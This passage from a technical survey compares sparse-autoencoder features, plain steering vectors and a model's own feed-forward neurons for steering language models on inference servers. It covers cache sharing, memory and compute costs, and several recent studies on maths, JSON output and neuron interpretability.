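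The choice of layer also affects serving, because edits at later layers leave more of the prompt's cache valid. In Llama 3.3 70B, an edit after layer 60 would leave 75% of the cache shareable, compared with 63% after layer 50. Arad and colleagues found that features with high output scores are concentrated in the last third of the model. But Goodfire prefers dictionaries near the middle of the model for steering, and the two groups tested different models, so an operator may have to try several layers.

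Goodfire claims, without giving figures, that narrow, sparse dictionaries steer better. If that is right, better steering would also need less memory and computation. A 16,384-latent dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B would take 0.54 GB at 16 bits instead of 2.1 GB, and its encoder would add about 0.2% to the model's arithmetic instead of 0.8%. This saving matters only when the server runs the full encoder.

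#### Mathematical reasoning

In October 2025, Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered Gemma 2 2B and 9B on four sets of maths problems, using either a single SAE feature or the average difference between activations with and without worked examples in the prompt. The SAE feature gave better results, but each result comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

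Steering at a constant strength often made the models repeat one word, so Xie started the edit at a strength of several hundred on the first generated token and let it decay to about 1 over eight or nine tokens. On a server, an edit like this could stop after the first dozen tokens, so the rest of a long answer would run at normal speed. The engine would have to track each request's position and update the edit's strength at every step.

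In Xie's JSON test, the plain vector produced valid JSON in 97.6% of cases, against 43.9% for the best SAE feature. These results don't support the abstract's description of the two methods as equal on instruction following. Adding the word "JSON" to the prompt gave 67.1%. For lower-case text, the plain vector scored 95.6%, the SAE features 91–92% and a direct instruction 80.0%, so prompting isn't always the best choice.

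Xie also notes that the maths feature had much the same effect as adding a guiding token to the prompt. If one extra token is enough, an operator has little reason to modify the engine.

### Steering with the model's own neurons

Each feed-forward block in a transformer already contains something like a dictionary. The block computes thousands of neuron activations, multiplies each by a fixed vector and adds the results to the residual stream. A neuron's vector is its column in the block's last matrix, the down projection, and plays the same role as a latent's decoder column. Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In November 2026, several groups argued that this problem was smaller than researchers had thought.

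Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered open-weight models with neurons' output vectors in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, work from the Anthropic Fellows Program. They chose neurons using the text that activates them, automated descriptions and estimates of what each neuron adds to the output. This steered the models about as well as trained methods did, and required no dictionary or labelled examples. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled data.

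The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, explains why this might work. A neuron may fire on many kinds of text, but it added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, adds the word "John" whether the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

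In work at Goodfire on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026) found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so most of the computation depends on relatively few strong activations. Given a short written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell text that activates it from random text with 95% accuracy. These results don't show how well neurons work for steering. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main function in each direction, positive or negative, but the estimate depends on the threshold for weak activations.

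In *Model Neuroscience*, Nous Research found the neurons behind some behaviours from as few as eight pairs of contrasting prompts, and steering those neurons left MMLU scores unchanged at every steering strength. This looks much better than the losses O'Brien and colleagues measured, but MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so it could miss damage to longer answers.

#### What neurons would save on a server

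A fixed edit takes the same compute at run time with neurons as with SAE latents, because the server adds one vector either way. Using neurons only spares the operator the work of training a dictionary. Labelling may take longer, though, because Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons (14,336 in each of its 32 layers), seven times the number of latents in Goodfire's dictionary for that model.

The savings are larger for edits and displays that depend on current feature values. An SAE needs an encoder to compute those values, but the model has already computed every neuron's activation. A server for Llama 3.3 70B that showed users the most active neurons wouldn't need the 1.07 GB encoder or its extra 0.8% of arithmetic. It would still have to find the largest activations and send them to the CPU.

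Clamping would also become simpler, because the engine can set a neuron to a chosen value by overwriting one number just before the down projection. With tensor parallelism, each neuron is on one GPU, so that GPU makes the change, and the usual merge carries it to the others exactly once. Different users could have different settings if a kernel looked up which numbers to overwrite for each token. Prefix caching would still be a problem.

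An edit that is the same for every user can be made directly in the weights. Setting a neuron's output column to zero switches the neuron off, and tripling the column triples its effect. The model then runs at its normal speed with CUDA graphs and no plug-in. The edit's effect still depends on the token to some extent, because a neuron that barely fires adds almost nothing even with a tripled column. An SAE latent can't be built into the weights this way, since the model has no matching unit to rescale.

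These savings follow from how transformers work, but nobody appears to have measured them on a production server. The evidence on steering quality is only weeks old and comes from open-weight models. An operator choosing a method in December 2026 could reasonably test neurons, along with a short prompt and a plain steering vector, before paying to train a dictionary.
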